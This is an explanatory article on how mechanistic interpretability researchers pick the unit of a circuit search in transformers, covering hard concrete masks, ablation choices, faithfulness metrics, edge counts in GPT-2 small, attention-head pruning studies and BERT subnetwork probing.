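# Choosing the unit of a circuit: weights, neurons, attention heads or edges

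## Circuits, masks and the units they can cover

A circuit is the subset of a neural network's units that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain part by part how a trained network computes its outputs. Even a small language model has more than a hundred million learned numbers, too many for anyone to read. If a small part of the model reproduces the behaviour on its own, a person can study that part instead of the whole model.

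Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, switching off one part after another and watching the output. They have since automated much of the search. One family of methods trains a mask, which gives each unit a number between 0 and 1, and then rounds these numbers to decide which units to keep and which to remove. The units can be single weights, neurons, attention heads or the connections between components, and published circuits differ in which they use. The size of the unit is called the granularity of the search, and it limits what the search can find. A mask over weights can show which part of an attention head matters, which a mask over heads cannot, but it may keep hundreds of thousands of weights, too many to explain much.

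### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model usually studied is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

At each token position the model holds a vector, in GPT-2 small a list of 768 numbers, which goes by the name of residual stream. It starts as the embedding, the vector that stands for the token and its place in the text. Each component then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of the i-th component as

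yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

where y₀ is the embedding. Because the stream is a sum, a component in layer 10 receives the output of a component in layer 2 as a separate term, just as it receives the output of layer 9. An experimenter can therefore alter that one term for that one reader and leave everything else as it was.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream. The match between one position's query and an earlier position's key determines how much of the earlier position's value the later position receives. The query, key and value have separate weights, so a head has three inputs, and different earlier components may matter for each. The MLP block processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072,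 applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is a neuron in the narrow sense, though some papers also count coordinates of other activations as neurons. The weights are the learned entries of the matrices in the heads and MLP blocks.

To describe connections, researchers represent the model as a graph. Each node is a component, usually an attention head or an MLP block, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the later one reads the earlier one's output. An edge is a much larger unit than a weight because it carries a vector of 768 numbers.

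### Three recurring tasks

A circuit is always defined for a particular task, and three tasks are common. Each consists of prompts on which the model shows a behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt on which the behaviour should disappear, and a score.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" (example from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, 2024). The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", before the scores are converted to probabilities. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024) corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. Conmy,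 Mavor-Parker and colleagues (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023) instead put three unrelated names in the same sentence.

The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which traced a circuit for it by hand. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 41 is a sensible continuation. The score is the total probability on 42 to 99 minus the total probability on 00 to 41. In the corrupted prompt the start year ends in 01, which no longer rules out low numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that a circuit could get a perfect score by answering 99 to every prompt. They add a narrower score that compares only the ten years above the start year with the ten below it.

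Mathwin and colleagues devised the gendered pronoun task in 2023. The model must complete "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", and the score is again a logit difference, here between the correct pronoun and the incorrect one. For the corrupted version, Conmy and colleagues use sentences like "That person is a really great friend, isn't". The task is easy to confuse with a separate test in Hanna and colleagues, which uses prompts such as "The nurse said that" to measure stereotypes about professions.

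These tasks are simple because GPT-2 small has to be able to do them. They are still in use; for example, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests on IOI and greater-than in that model. Reusing the tasks lets researchers compare results from different years. However, all three are much easier than the hardest things current models do, and a unit that works well for them may not work well on other tasks.

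### What replaces a removed unit

To remove a unit, an experimenter has to replace its output, since later components still need an input. This replacement is called an ablation. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Interchange ablation, sometimes called resample ablation or activation patching, sets it to its value when the model runs on the corrupted prompt.

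The choice of ablation changes what a circuit has to contain. Zero ablation deletes everything the unit contributed, and zero is an arbitrary value that the unit may never produce in normal operation. Mean and interchange ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts and preserve what is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. In IOI the sentence frame stays the same and the names change, so a unit that merely tracks English grammar can drop out of the circuit with little effect on performance under interchange ablation, but the circuit may have to keep it under zero ablation. Researchers still disagree about which replacement is right.

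There is also the matter of who sees the replacement. If an experimenter ablates a node, every later component receives the altered output. If the experimenter ablates an edge, only the component at the end of that edge does. Hanna and colleagues write this out for a node v. Let i(e) be 1 if the edge e from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not; let z(u) be the output of u in the present run and z′(u) its output on the corrupted prompt. Then v receives

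the sum, over all edges e from some u to v, of i(e) · z(u) + (1 − i(e)) · z′(u).

When every i(e) is 1, this is the ordinary model on the ordinary prompt, and when every i(e) is 0, it is the model on the corrupted prompt. The value z(u) is computed with the ablations in place, so u may already have received partly corrupted inputs. The corruption accumulates from one unit to the next, which makes the test demanding.

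### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. High faithfulness justifies studying the circuit instead of the full model.

One way to measure how closely a circuit matches the full model is to compare their task scores. If the full model scores b on the clean prompts and b′ on the corrupted ones, and the circuit scores m, then Hanna and colleagues report (m − b′)/(b − b′). For example, if the model has a logit difference of 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit with a logit difference of 3 scores 0.75. The problem with such scores is that models contain components that work against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out may do the task better than the model does. Conmy and colleagues had this problem when they optimised task scores directly, and they came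 to prefer KL divergence as the least flawed measure they tried.

The KL divergence compares the full model's probabilities P with the circuit's probabilities Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens y. It is 0 if the two agree exactly and positive otherwise, so a circuit that outdoes the model pays for the difference just as a worse one does. For a sense of scale, suppose the model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit divides its probability evenly between "Mary" and "John". The divergence is then log 2, about 0.69. An IOI circuit with a divergence near that value is little better than a coin toss between the two names.

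To test completeness, the experimenter does the opposite, removing the circuit and measuring how badly the rest of the model does the task. If the model still succeeds, the circuit has missed something. A faithful circuit can fail this test when another part of the model can do the same job. Conmy and colleagues give a minimal example, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is an OR gate when x and y are each 0 or 1. (ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone.) When both inputs are 1, either alone keeps the output at 1. A circuit that contains only x therefore reproduces the output perfectly, yet removing x changes nothing, because y is still there. When they built such a gate into a toy transformer, their automated search found only one of the two inputs.

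### The search as an optimisation

The full network is perfectly faithful and perfectly complete, and it explains nothing. Size therefore has to enter the problem. Bhaskar and colleagues state the search this way: among all subgraphs C of the full graph G, find the one that minimises the average divergence between the outputs of G and C over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, subject to

1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c.

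Here |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and in the model, and c is the required sparsity, the share of edges removed. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reverses the trade-off by minimizing the size of the subgraph while keeping its performance within a margin ε of the full model's. Neither version includes completeness or rewards keeping parts that the circuit can work without, so completeness needs to be checked afterwards.

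Trying every subset is infeasible, since the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone allow 2¹⁴⁴ circuits, about 2 × 10⁴³. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, can handle enormous numbers of variables. But it works by changing each variable slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so it can't be applied directly to variables that can only be 0 or 1.

### Making a yes-or-no choice trainable

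Most mask methods get around this with a technique from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which was developed to shrink networks rather than to find circuits. The technique replaces each yes-or-no choice with a random one and trains the probabilities. The paper's contribution was to make the random choice with the hard concrete distribution, which often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still lets a gradient through.

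Each unit gets one trainable number, log α. To draw a value for its mask, the method picks a random u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

s̄ = s · (ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature β controls how strongly s is concentrated near 0 and 1; Louizos and colleagues set it to 2/3. The second line stretches the range to run from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, and the third clamps the result to between 0 and 1. With these constants, any s below 1/12 gives a mask of exactly 0, and any s above 11/12 gives exactly 1.

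All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on log α. For a given u, the mask is a deterministic function of log α, so the gradient can pass through it. The gradient is zero where the clamp is active, but a new u at the next training step may land in the sloping part, and averaging over the noise smooths out the corners. Louizos and colleagues discuss the alternatives. Estimating the gradient from random binary draws gives very noisy estimates. Ignoring the step function when computing the gradient gives a biased gradient. Without the stretch, a mask never reaches exactly 0, so no unit is fully removed.

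The training loss has a second part, which puts a price on open masks. Counting them directly would bring the step function back, so the penalty uses the probability that a mask is not zero, which has a simple form:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β · log(−γ/ζ)).

With the constants above, this is roughly sigmoid(log α + 1.6). A unit with log α = 0 is at least partly open in 83% of draws, fully open in 17% and shut in 17%. At log α = −3, it is at least partly open in only about 20%. The sum of these probabilities over all units is the expected number of open masks, and a coefficient λ sets the penalty for each. A unit stays open if removing it would raise the rest of the loss by more than that penalty. Because the penalty depends only on whether a mask is open, it does not shrink the remaining weights, unlike a penalty on weight size.

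At the end the noise has to go. Louizos and colleagues use the fixed value

ẑ = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α) · (ζ − γ) + γ)),

which is 0 for log α below about −2.4, 1 for log α above about 2.4, and a fraction in between. For compressing a network a fraction is harmless, because one can multiply it into the weight. A circuit needs a decision. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the mask values, take that average as the share of units to keep, and search for the threshold that rounds exactly this share up to 1; it usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* has a name for the result, a hard circuit, as against a soft one with fractional masks. Rounding can cost some faithfulness, so the number that counts is the one measured on the hard circuit.

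Circuit searches changed the method in two other ways. First, they freeze the weights, which Louizos and colleagues trained together with the masks, because the aim is to describe the model as it is. Second, Conmy and colleagues used the mask to blend two activations, z · (clean value) + (1 − z) · (corrupted value), so a closed mask produces an interchange ablation. In Louizos and colleagues' method, the mask multiplied a weight, so a closed mask produced a zero ablation. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) had already applied the same distribution, with the same stretch, to a frozen language model, but still used zeros as the replacement.

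The formula works for any kind of unit. A single mask z can gate one weight, one edge, or all the weights of a neuron if they share it. When Louizos and colleagues let a group of weights share a mask, they multiplied its penalty by the size of the group, so that the penalty still reflected the number of weights. If a circuit search applies the same penalty to every mask, keeping an attention head adds no more to the total penalty than keeping a single weight.

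### Counting the units of GPT-2 small

The choice of unit determines how many masks a search trains and what a sparsity figure means. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 36,864 MLP neurons. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 and two MLP matrices of 768 × 3,072. These contain about 7.1 million weights per layer, or about 85 million across all 12 layers. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives the model's total as 124.5 million parameters. Most of the remaining parameters are in the token embeddings, which circuit searches commonly leave unmasked.

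Edges take a little more work to count. With the layers numbered l = 0 to 11, the stream before layer l holds the embedding plus the outputs of 13 components (12 heads and an MLP block) from each earlier layer, or 1 + 13l terms. Each of the 12 heads in layer l reads all of these terms three times, for query, key and value. That makes 36 × (1 + 13l) edges into the heads of layer l, and 31,320 over all layers. The MLP block also reads the outputs of the 12 heads in its own layer, so it reads 13 × (l + 1) terms, which adds 1,014 edges over all layers. The final output reads the embedding and all 156 components, which adds another 157. The total is 32,491, the figure that Hanna and colleagues give.

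Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges for the same model. They split each head into four nodes, for query, key, value and output, and include the three links inside each head, 432 across the model. Other conventions change the total much more. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports 10,296 edges, which matches a count of only the edges into heads from earlier heads and MLP blocks, without the three-way split. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, so the total depends on the length of the sentence. It reports an average of about 593,000 edges for one form of the IOI prompt.

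A claim that a circuit is "99% sparse" therefore says very little until one knows what the 99% counts.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Left at 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 12 | none |
| Attention head | 144 | 1 |
| Edge (32,491 convention) | 32,491 | about 325 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | about 369 |
| Weight in attention and MLP matrices | about 85 million | about 850,000 |

At 99% sparsity, only one of the 144 heads remains, which is rarely enough for a task, so circuits of heads are unlikely to be that sparse. The same threshold is much less restrictive for edges. Linking each of the 156 components once to the embedding and once to the output takes 312 edges, so a circuit with 325 edges can include every head and every MLP block in the model. That circuit would be 99% sparse in edges and 0% sparse in components. For weights, the 850,000 that remain could fill four whole heads,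 at about 197,000 weights each, or be scattered across all 144.

Converting from nodes to edges also makes a circuit look sparser. An edge survives only if both its ends do, so a search that keeps a random tenth of the components keeps only a little over 1% of the edges. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand in 2023 uses 26 of the 144 heads, which makes it 82% sparse in heads. Conmy and colleagues wrote the same circuit as 1,041 edges, and it is about 97% sparse when measured that way.

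## Masks over whole attention heads

In 2019, two teams working separately removed whole attention heads from trained transformers. They wanted to learn what the heads contribute and how many a model needs, not to find a circuit.

### Trained gates in a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate from English. In these models, an encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder produces the translation. The encoder has 6 layers of 8 heads, and these 48 heads move information between the English words. In the decoder, 48 heads move information between the words translated so far, and another 48 bring in information from the encoder. The team pruned heads from two English-Russian models, one trained on film and television subtitles and the other on WMT, a standard collection of translated text with much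 longer sentences.

Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and trained the gates with the method of Louizos and colleagues, using one gate per head instead of one per weight. Closing a gate zero-ablates its head. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully shut, so rounding them changed little. Training started from the finished translation model and updated both the gates and the encoder's weights. The decoder was frozen because it might otherwise have learned to perform the functions of the missing encoder heads.

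BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The full models scored 32.4 on subtitles and 29.6 on WMT. With only 4 of its 48 encoder heads left, the subtitle model lost 0.25 points. The WMT model needed 10 encoder heads to stay within 0.15 points.

The team then put gates on all 144 heads. Removing 69 of them did not lower the WMT model's score. With only 26 heads left, the model scored 0.7 points lower. Only 5 of those 26 were in the encoder, while 12 were decoder heads that read from it. It is unsurprising that so many of these decoder heads remained, since they are the only route from the English sentence to the translation. A new model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored another half point lower, so heads seem to learn useful roles more easily when there are many of them.

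### The roles of the surviving heads

Before pruning anything, Voita and colleagues had examined what the encoder heads attend to, and they defined three roles.

A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the previous or next token.

A head is syntactic if its largest weight tends to link two words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. The team compared the attention weights with the output of an automatic parser. Many related words stand at a typical distance from each other, so a head had to do at least 10% better than a baseline that always guesses the most common distance. In the WMT model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the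 time, against 72% for the baseline, which is little evidence of syntax.

The third role, attending to rare words, belonged to a single head in the first layer. In the subtitle model, this head picked out the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

When the gates had cut the subtitle encoder to 17 heads, all of these roles were still present. The team took this as confirmation that the specialised heads are the important ones. With fewer heads, however, the roles began to change. Some positional heads also started to track grammatical relations, which was possible because their weights were still being trained. A head's role in the pruned model may therefore differ from its role in the original.

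### An importance score without retraining

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, kept the weights fixed. They used an English-French translation model with 6 layers and 16 heads per layer for each of three kinds of attention, or 288 heads in total. They also used BERT, a 12-layer language model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

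"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) first tested a translation model by zeroing one head at a time. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference, and zeroing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. The paper then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder it lowered the model's BLEU score from 36.05 to 22.49.

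Single removals say little about what happens when many heads go at once, and there are too many combinations to try. The team therefore ranked the heads by a score. Each head h gets a mask ξₕ, which is 1 in the normal model, and its importance is

Iₕ = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξₕ|,

where L is the loss. The derivative is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the head were switched off. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others could average out to zero and look useless. One forward and one backward pass per input give the derivatives for all heads together, so no mask has to be trained. The team normalised the scores within each layer and removed heads from the bottom of the ranking, a tenth of the total at each step. Conmy and colleagues later adapted this score as a baseline for their edge search.

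Removing about 20% of the translation model's heads, or about 40% of BERT's, did not visibly reduce quality. Removing more reduced it sharply. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60% of its heads.

These figures are much lower than those of Voita and colleagues, who removed 48% of all heads from their WMT model without losing translation quality. Retraining probably explains much of the difference, because it lets the remaining weights adjust to the missing heads. But the models also differ in size and target language, and the score rates each head separately, whereas training gates together can select heads that work well as a group. The figures without retraining are more relevant to circuits.

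### Why the head is a convenient unit

A model has far fewer heads than weights, so a researcher can test every head individually, and a full search is quick even on larger models. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained one gate per head on frozen Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and report that fitting the gates takes minutes.

Removing whole heads also makes a model faster, because its matrices shrink. When Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads, the model processed large batches 17.5% faster. Setting scattered individual weights to zero leaves the matrices the same size, so it doesn't speed up the model on ordinary hardware.

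Attention heads appeal to interpretability researchers mainly because each head has an attention pattern, a table showing how strongly each token attends to each earlier one (or, in an encoder, to any other). A person can look at the pattern and see, for example, that a head links verbs to their objects, while a single model weight offers nothing comparable to inspect. The pattern is less helpful in many newer models, where a large share of heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that share as 43% to 78% in models of about a billion parameters.

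### What one gate per head leaves out

A gate scales a head's whole output, so it cannot separate where the head attends from what it passes on. For example, a search might keep a positional head that always attends to the previous token. Its queries and keys may need only positional information, while its values carry the word that the task depends on. In another head, the choice of where to attend may be crucial, but the mask is 1 for both heads.

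Giving each channel of an attention head's output its own score shows which parts of the output matter, but it still does not separate the choice of where to attend from the information that the head moves. The toolkit in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) can score heads this way or give each head a single score. In GPT-2 small, scoring by channel produces 64 scores per head. In the toolkit, "neurons" refers to both these channels and the units of the MLP blocks.

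A head mask also hides which connections a head uses. A head in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small can read the embedding and 65 earlier outputs through each of its three inputs, which makes 198 incoming edges. Its output goes to 216 inputs of later heads, 7 MLP blocks and the final output, for another 224 edges. One gate opens or shuts all 422 edges together. If a search keeps this head and one in the ninth layer, the mask is the same whether the later head depends on the earlier one or the two contribute to the output independently.

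Finally, masking only heads makes fewer of them appear to matter, because every MLP block is still running and the model needs fewer heads. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, extended the score of Michel and colleagues to MLP blocks and pruned BERT until it fell to 90% of its full performance. When they removed only heads, 22% of the heads remained, compared with 49% when they removed MLP blocks as well.

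### Surviving a search and doing the job

Both 2019 studies judged heads by quality on a whole task. Translation involves agreement, word order, names and much else, and a head is kept if removing it would lower average quality by more than the penalty or the ranking allows. A head that handles one rare construction perfectly may be removed because few test sentences need it.

It is also risky to infer why a surviving head matters from its attention pattern. If a head that links verbs to subjects survives, translations probably suffer without it, but the reason may be something else the head does that its attention pattern does not reveal. One could test this by removing the head and counting errors in verb agreement, but neither team did. Both measured only overall quality after removing heads. Only Voita and colleagues examined attention patterns, and they did so separately.

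A different set of heads might also have done equally well. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times on each of nine language tasks, changing only the random seed, and compared which heads survived. Agreement between the five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At each step most heads had similarly low scores, so small differences determined which ones were removed. The surviving heads also didn't stand out for having meaningful attention patterns. However, each seed produced a slightly different fine-tuned model, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models.

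Nam and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the model fixed and repeating only the search. To separate heads that matter from heads that merely happen to stay, they fitted the gates twice from a common starting point, once with a slight push towards open and once with a slight push towards shut. A head that stays open both times supports the task, one that stays shut both times interferes with it, and one that follows the push is irrelevant. On a set of syntax tasks, about a quarter of the heads counted as supporting the task. But only 0.7% to 1.5% did so in all ten runs, depending on the model, while around 70% did so in at least one.

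So fine-tuning alone does not explain the low agreement. The models seem to contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, much like the OR gate described earlier, where either input is enough. A search returns one of these sets. A head that survives one run therefore belongs to a set that works, but the model may not need it. Nam and colleagues add that their method does not explain why a head matters or what it computes.

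A narrower task makes the inference safer, because there are fewer other reasons for a head to survive. But even a simple task may have several parts. To give the opposite of a word after ten examples, a model must infer from the examples that it should produce opposites, then produce one. A single head mask mixes the heads for both steps. Nam and colleagues separated them by training one mask to make the model fail when the task was given through examples but still succeed when it was given as an instruction, and another to do the reverse. In a test on forming plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. The separation was less clean on some other tasks.

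### Head masks on one narrow behaviour

Researchers still train masks over heads, now often for a single behaviour. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used such masks to study how models copy irrelevant words from earlier in a prompt. For example, the probability of "Tokyo" goes up after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar masks to study a sentence-level version of the effect.

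Zheng and Shi wanted to know whether each of 19 kinds of relation, such as countries and capitals or wholes and parts, had its own copying heads. They trained a mask over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, where a value of 1 means the head is removed. They trained the mask to favor removals that raised the score of the right answer relative to the distracting one, then zeroed the 80 heads with the highest mask scores.

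Recovery is the improvement in the right answer's lead divided by the amount the distraction had reduced that lead. Heads found on a mixture of all relations had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for heads found on the relation being tested. Heads that the separate searches rarely found had a recovery of only 0.08, so most of the effect came from heads that the searches found repeatedly.

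A recovery above 1 means the right answer ended up further ahead than it had been without any distraction. Removing these heads therefore does more than cancel the copying, and some of them probably have other functions that a gate on the whole head also switches off. The experiment also tests only the removal of the 80 heads, so it does not show that they could produce the copying on their own, which a test of faithfulness would require.

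## One mask at nine sizes, from a matrix to a single weight

The studies of attention heads used different models, tasks and training methods, so we can learn little about the choice of unit by comparing them. Cao and colleagues ran the same search on the same model at nine sizes of unit, from a whole weight matrix down to a single weight. They used BERT and three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on; dependency parsing, which finds the word that each word depends on and names the relation; and named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations.

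### Probing by removal

BERT learns by filling in missing words, so it has no output for any of these tasks. To find out whether it has learned some grammar, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. If the probe tags words accurately, the vectors presumably contain the information. But a probe with enough parameters can learn the task by itself, and then its accuracy is weak evidence of what BERT has learned.

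Cao and colleagues instead looked for a part of BERT that does the task. They froze BERT's weights and trained hard concrete masks that set some of them to zero. They also trained a classification head on top, which for tagging and entity recognition is one linear layer. (This head is an output layer, not an attention head.) The baseline was a conventional probe, which leaves BERT whole and puts an extra trainable MLP layer between BERT and the same kind of classification head. Both methods train new parameters, but the masks can only remove weights that BERT already has.

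BERT does not tag words on its own, so the subnetwork has no original behaviour to reproduce, and faithfulness in the sense used for circuits does not apply. The search instead maximises accuracy on human labels.

### Sharing one mask across a block

To change the size of the unit, Cao and colleagues let a block of neighbouring weights share one mask value z. Each weight wᵢ in the block becomes z · wᵢ, so all of them stay or go together. The gradient that trains the mask is

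∂L/∂z = Σ wᵢ · ∂L/∂(z · wᵢ),

where L is the loss and the sum runs over the block. The mask responds only to the block's combined effect. If half of the weights help and the other half hurt equally, the two halves cancel and the search has no reason to move the mask either way, apart from the penalty on open masks. A smaller block could keep the first half and drop the second.

The penalty is the average probability that a mask is open. With blocks of equal size, closing a tenth of the masks removes a tenth of the weights and lowers the penalty by the same amount at every granularity.

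Like GPT-2 small, BERT has 12 layers with four attention matrices and two MLP matrices each, or 72 in all. A footnote in the paper treats all of them as 768 × 768, which gives these totals:

| Block sharing one mask | Weights per mask | Masks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 768 × 768 (matrix) | 589,824 | 72 |
| 768 × 192 | 147,456 | 288 |
| 768 × 24 | 18,432 | 2,304 |
| 768 × 6 | 4,608 | 9,216 |
| 768 × 1 (neuron) | 768 | 55,296 |
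| 192 × 1 | 192 | 221,184 |
| 24 × 1 | 24 | 1,769,472 |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 7,077,888 |
| 1 × 1 (weight) | 1 | 42,467,328 |

The footnote simplifies the MLP matrices, which are really four times as large. The true number of single weights is therefore about 85 million, as in GPT-2 small, which is twice the figure in the last row. The 72 at the top is still correct if one mask covers a whole matrix, whatever its shape.

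By "neuron" Cao and colleagues mean one column of any of these matrices, including the attention matrices.

None of the nine sizes corresponds to an attention head. A mask over a whole query matrix covers the queries of all 12 heads in the layer, so it cannot isolate one head. But it can remove a layer's queries while keeping its values, which a gate on a whole head cannot do. Two units of similar size can therefore divide the model differently, so granularity involves more than size.

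### Neuron masks on trained and random networks

For their main comparison, Cao and colleagues used neuron masks and ran each probe on three versions of BERT: the trained model, one with its 12-layer encoder reset to random weights but its trained word embeddings kept, and one with both the encoder and the embeddings reset. A good probe should do well on the trained model and badly on the other two, which contain little or nothing for it to find. They also fine-tuned all of BERT's weights to see how much of each task the model could learn from scratch.

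| Task | Method | Trained | Encoder reset | All reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Neuron mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Neuron mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Entities | Neuron mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
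| | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

Parsing gives the clearest result. Its score is the percentage of words that the probe attaches to the right word with the right relation. On trained BERT, the mask beats the MLP probe by 10 points, but the two are level when the encoder is reset. The mask's extra accuracy must therefore come from something BERT learned in training. Fine-tuning reaches 79.10 even from a random encoder, so a method with enough freedom can learn the task quite well, and neuron masks evidently have much less freedom.

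Part-of-speech tagging is less informative, because all three methods score about 87 even with a random encoder. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the embeddings are enough to look it up.

The paper also claims that the mask does worse than the MLP probe on random models, which would mean it is less able to learn a task by itself. The mask does worse in only three of the six comparisons, and only one of the differences is large (22 points, on entities with everything reset). On tagging, the mask does slightly better than the MLP probe on both random models. The evidence for the mask is that it gains more from BERT's training than the MLP probe does on all three tasks.

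Cao and colleagues then raised the penalty as far as accuracy allowed and counted the weights that survived in the attention part of each layer. In trained BERT, tagging used the lowest layers, parsing somewhat higher ones and entity recognition the highest. Earlier work had found the same order by training a classifier at each layer. With a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers. The finding about BERT is real but coarse, because it shows only which layers matter, even though the search chose among 55,296 neurons.

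### Accuracy against bits

Cao and colleagues used the nine sizes when they measured a probe's complexity, which they counted as the number of bits needed to write down what the probe has learned. Each mask takes one bit, for keep or remove, so a search over matrices takes 72 bits, a search over neurons 55,296, and a search over weights about 42 million. For the MLP probe, they reduced complexity by narrowing the extra layer. Its parameters are real numbers, and the number of bits each one needs depends on precision, so they drew one curve at 1 bit per parameter and another at 32.

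On trained BERT, the mask was more accurate than the MLP probe at every level of complexity, even when each MLP parameter was counted as only 1 bit. For tagging and parsing, the mask's accuracy was already high at 72 bits, while the MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

Seventy-two yes-or-no choices can encode very little English grammar, so most of the skill at that end of the curve has to come from BERT. However, the bit count leaves out the classification head, which has 768 weights for every tag. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the MLP probe. At its narrowest, the probe's extra layer reduces each of BERT's vectors to a single number before the classification head, which discards most of the information in them, whereas a search over matrices can keep most of BERT's matrices. The sharp drop in the MLP probe's accuracy is probably due as much to this lost information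 as to a shortage of bits.

The mask's side of the curve is the useful part for choosing a unit. If 72 masks are enough for good parsing, millions are not needed to show that BERT can parse, though they may still be needed to identify which weights it uses to do so.

### How a mask can build a skill

The risk grows as the units get smaller. With 72 masks, there are 2⁷² possible networks, or about 5 × 10²¹. With 42 million masks, the number of possible networks has more than 12 million digits, and some of those networks may do the task well even though the original network never did.

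Experiments on networks with random weights, which have no skill to find, show that a mask can learn an entire image classification task itself. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) left the random weights untrained and trained only a mask over each one. The masked networks recognised handwritten digits with 95.3% accuracy, against 97.7% for a network with trained weights and about 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, one masked network reached 65.4%, against 75.4% with trained weights. Rescaling the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones raised that to 71.7%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reported masked random networks that matched the accuracy of a fully trained network.

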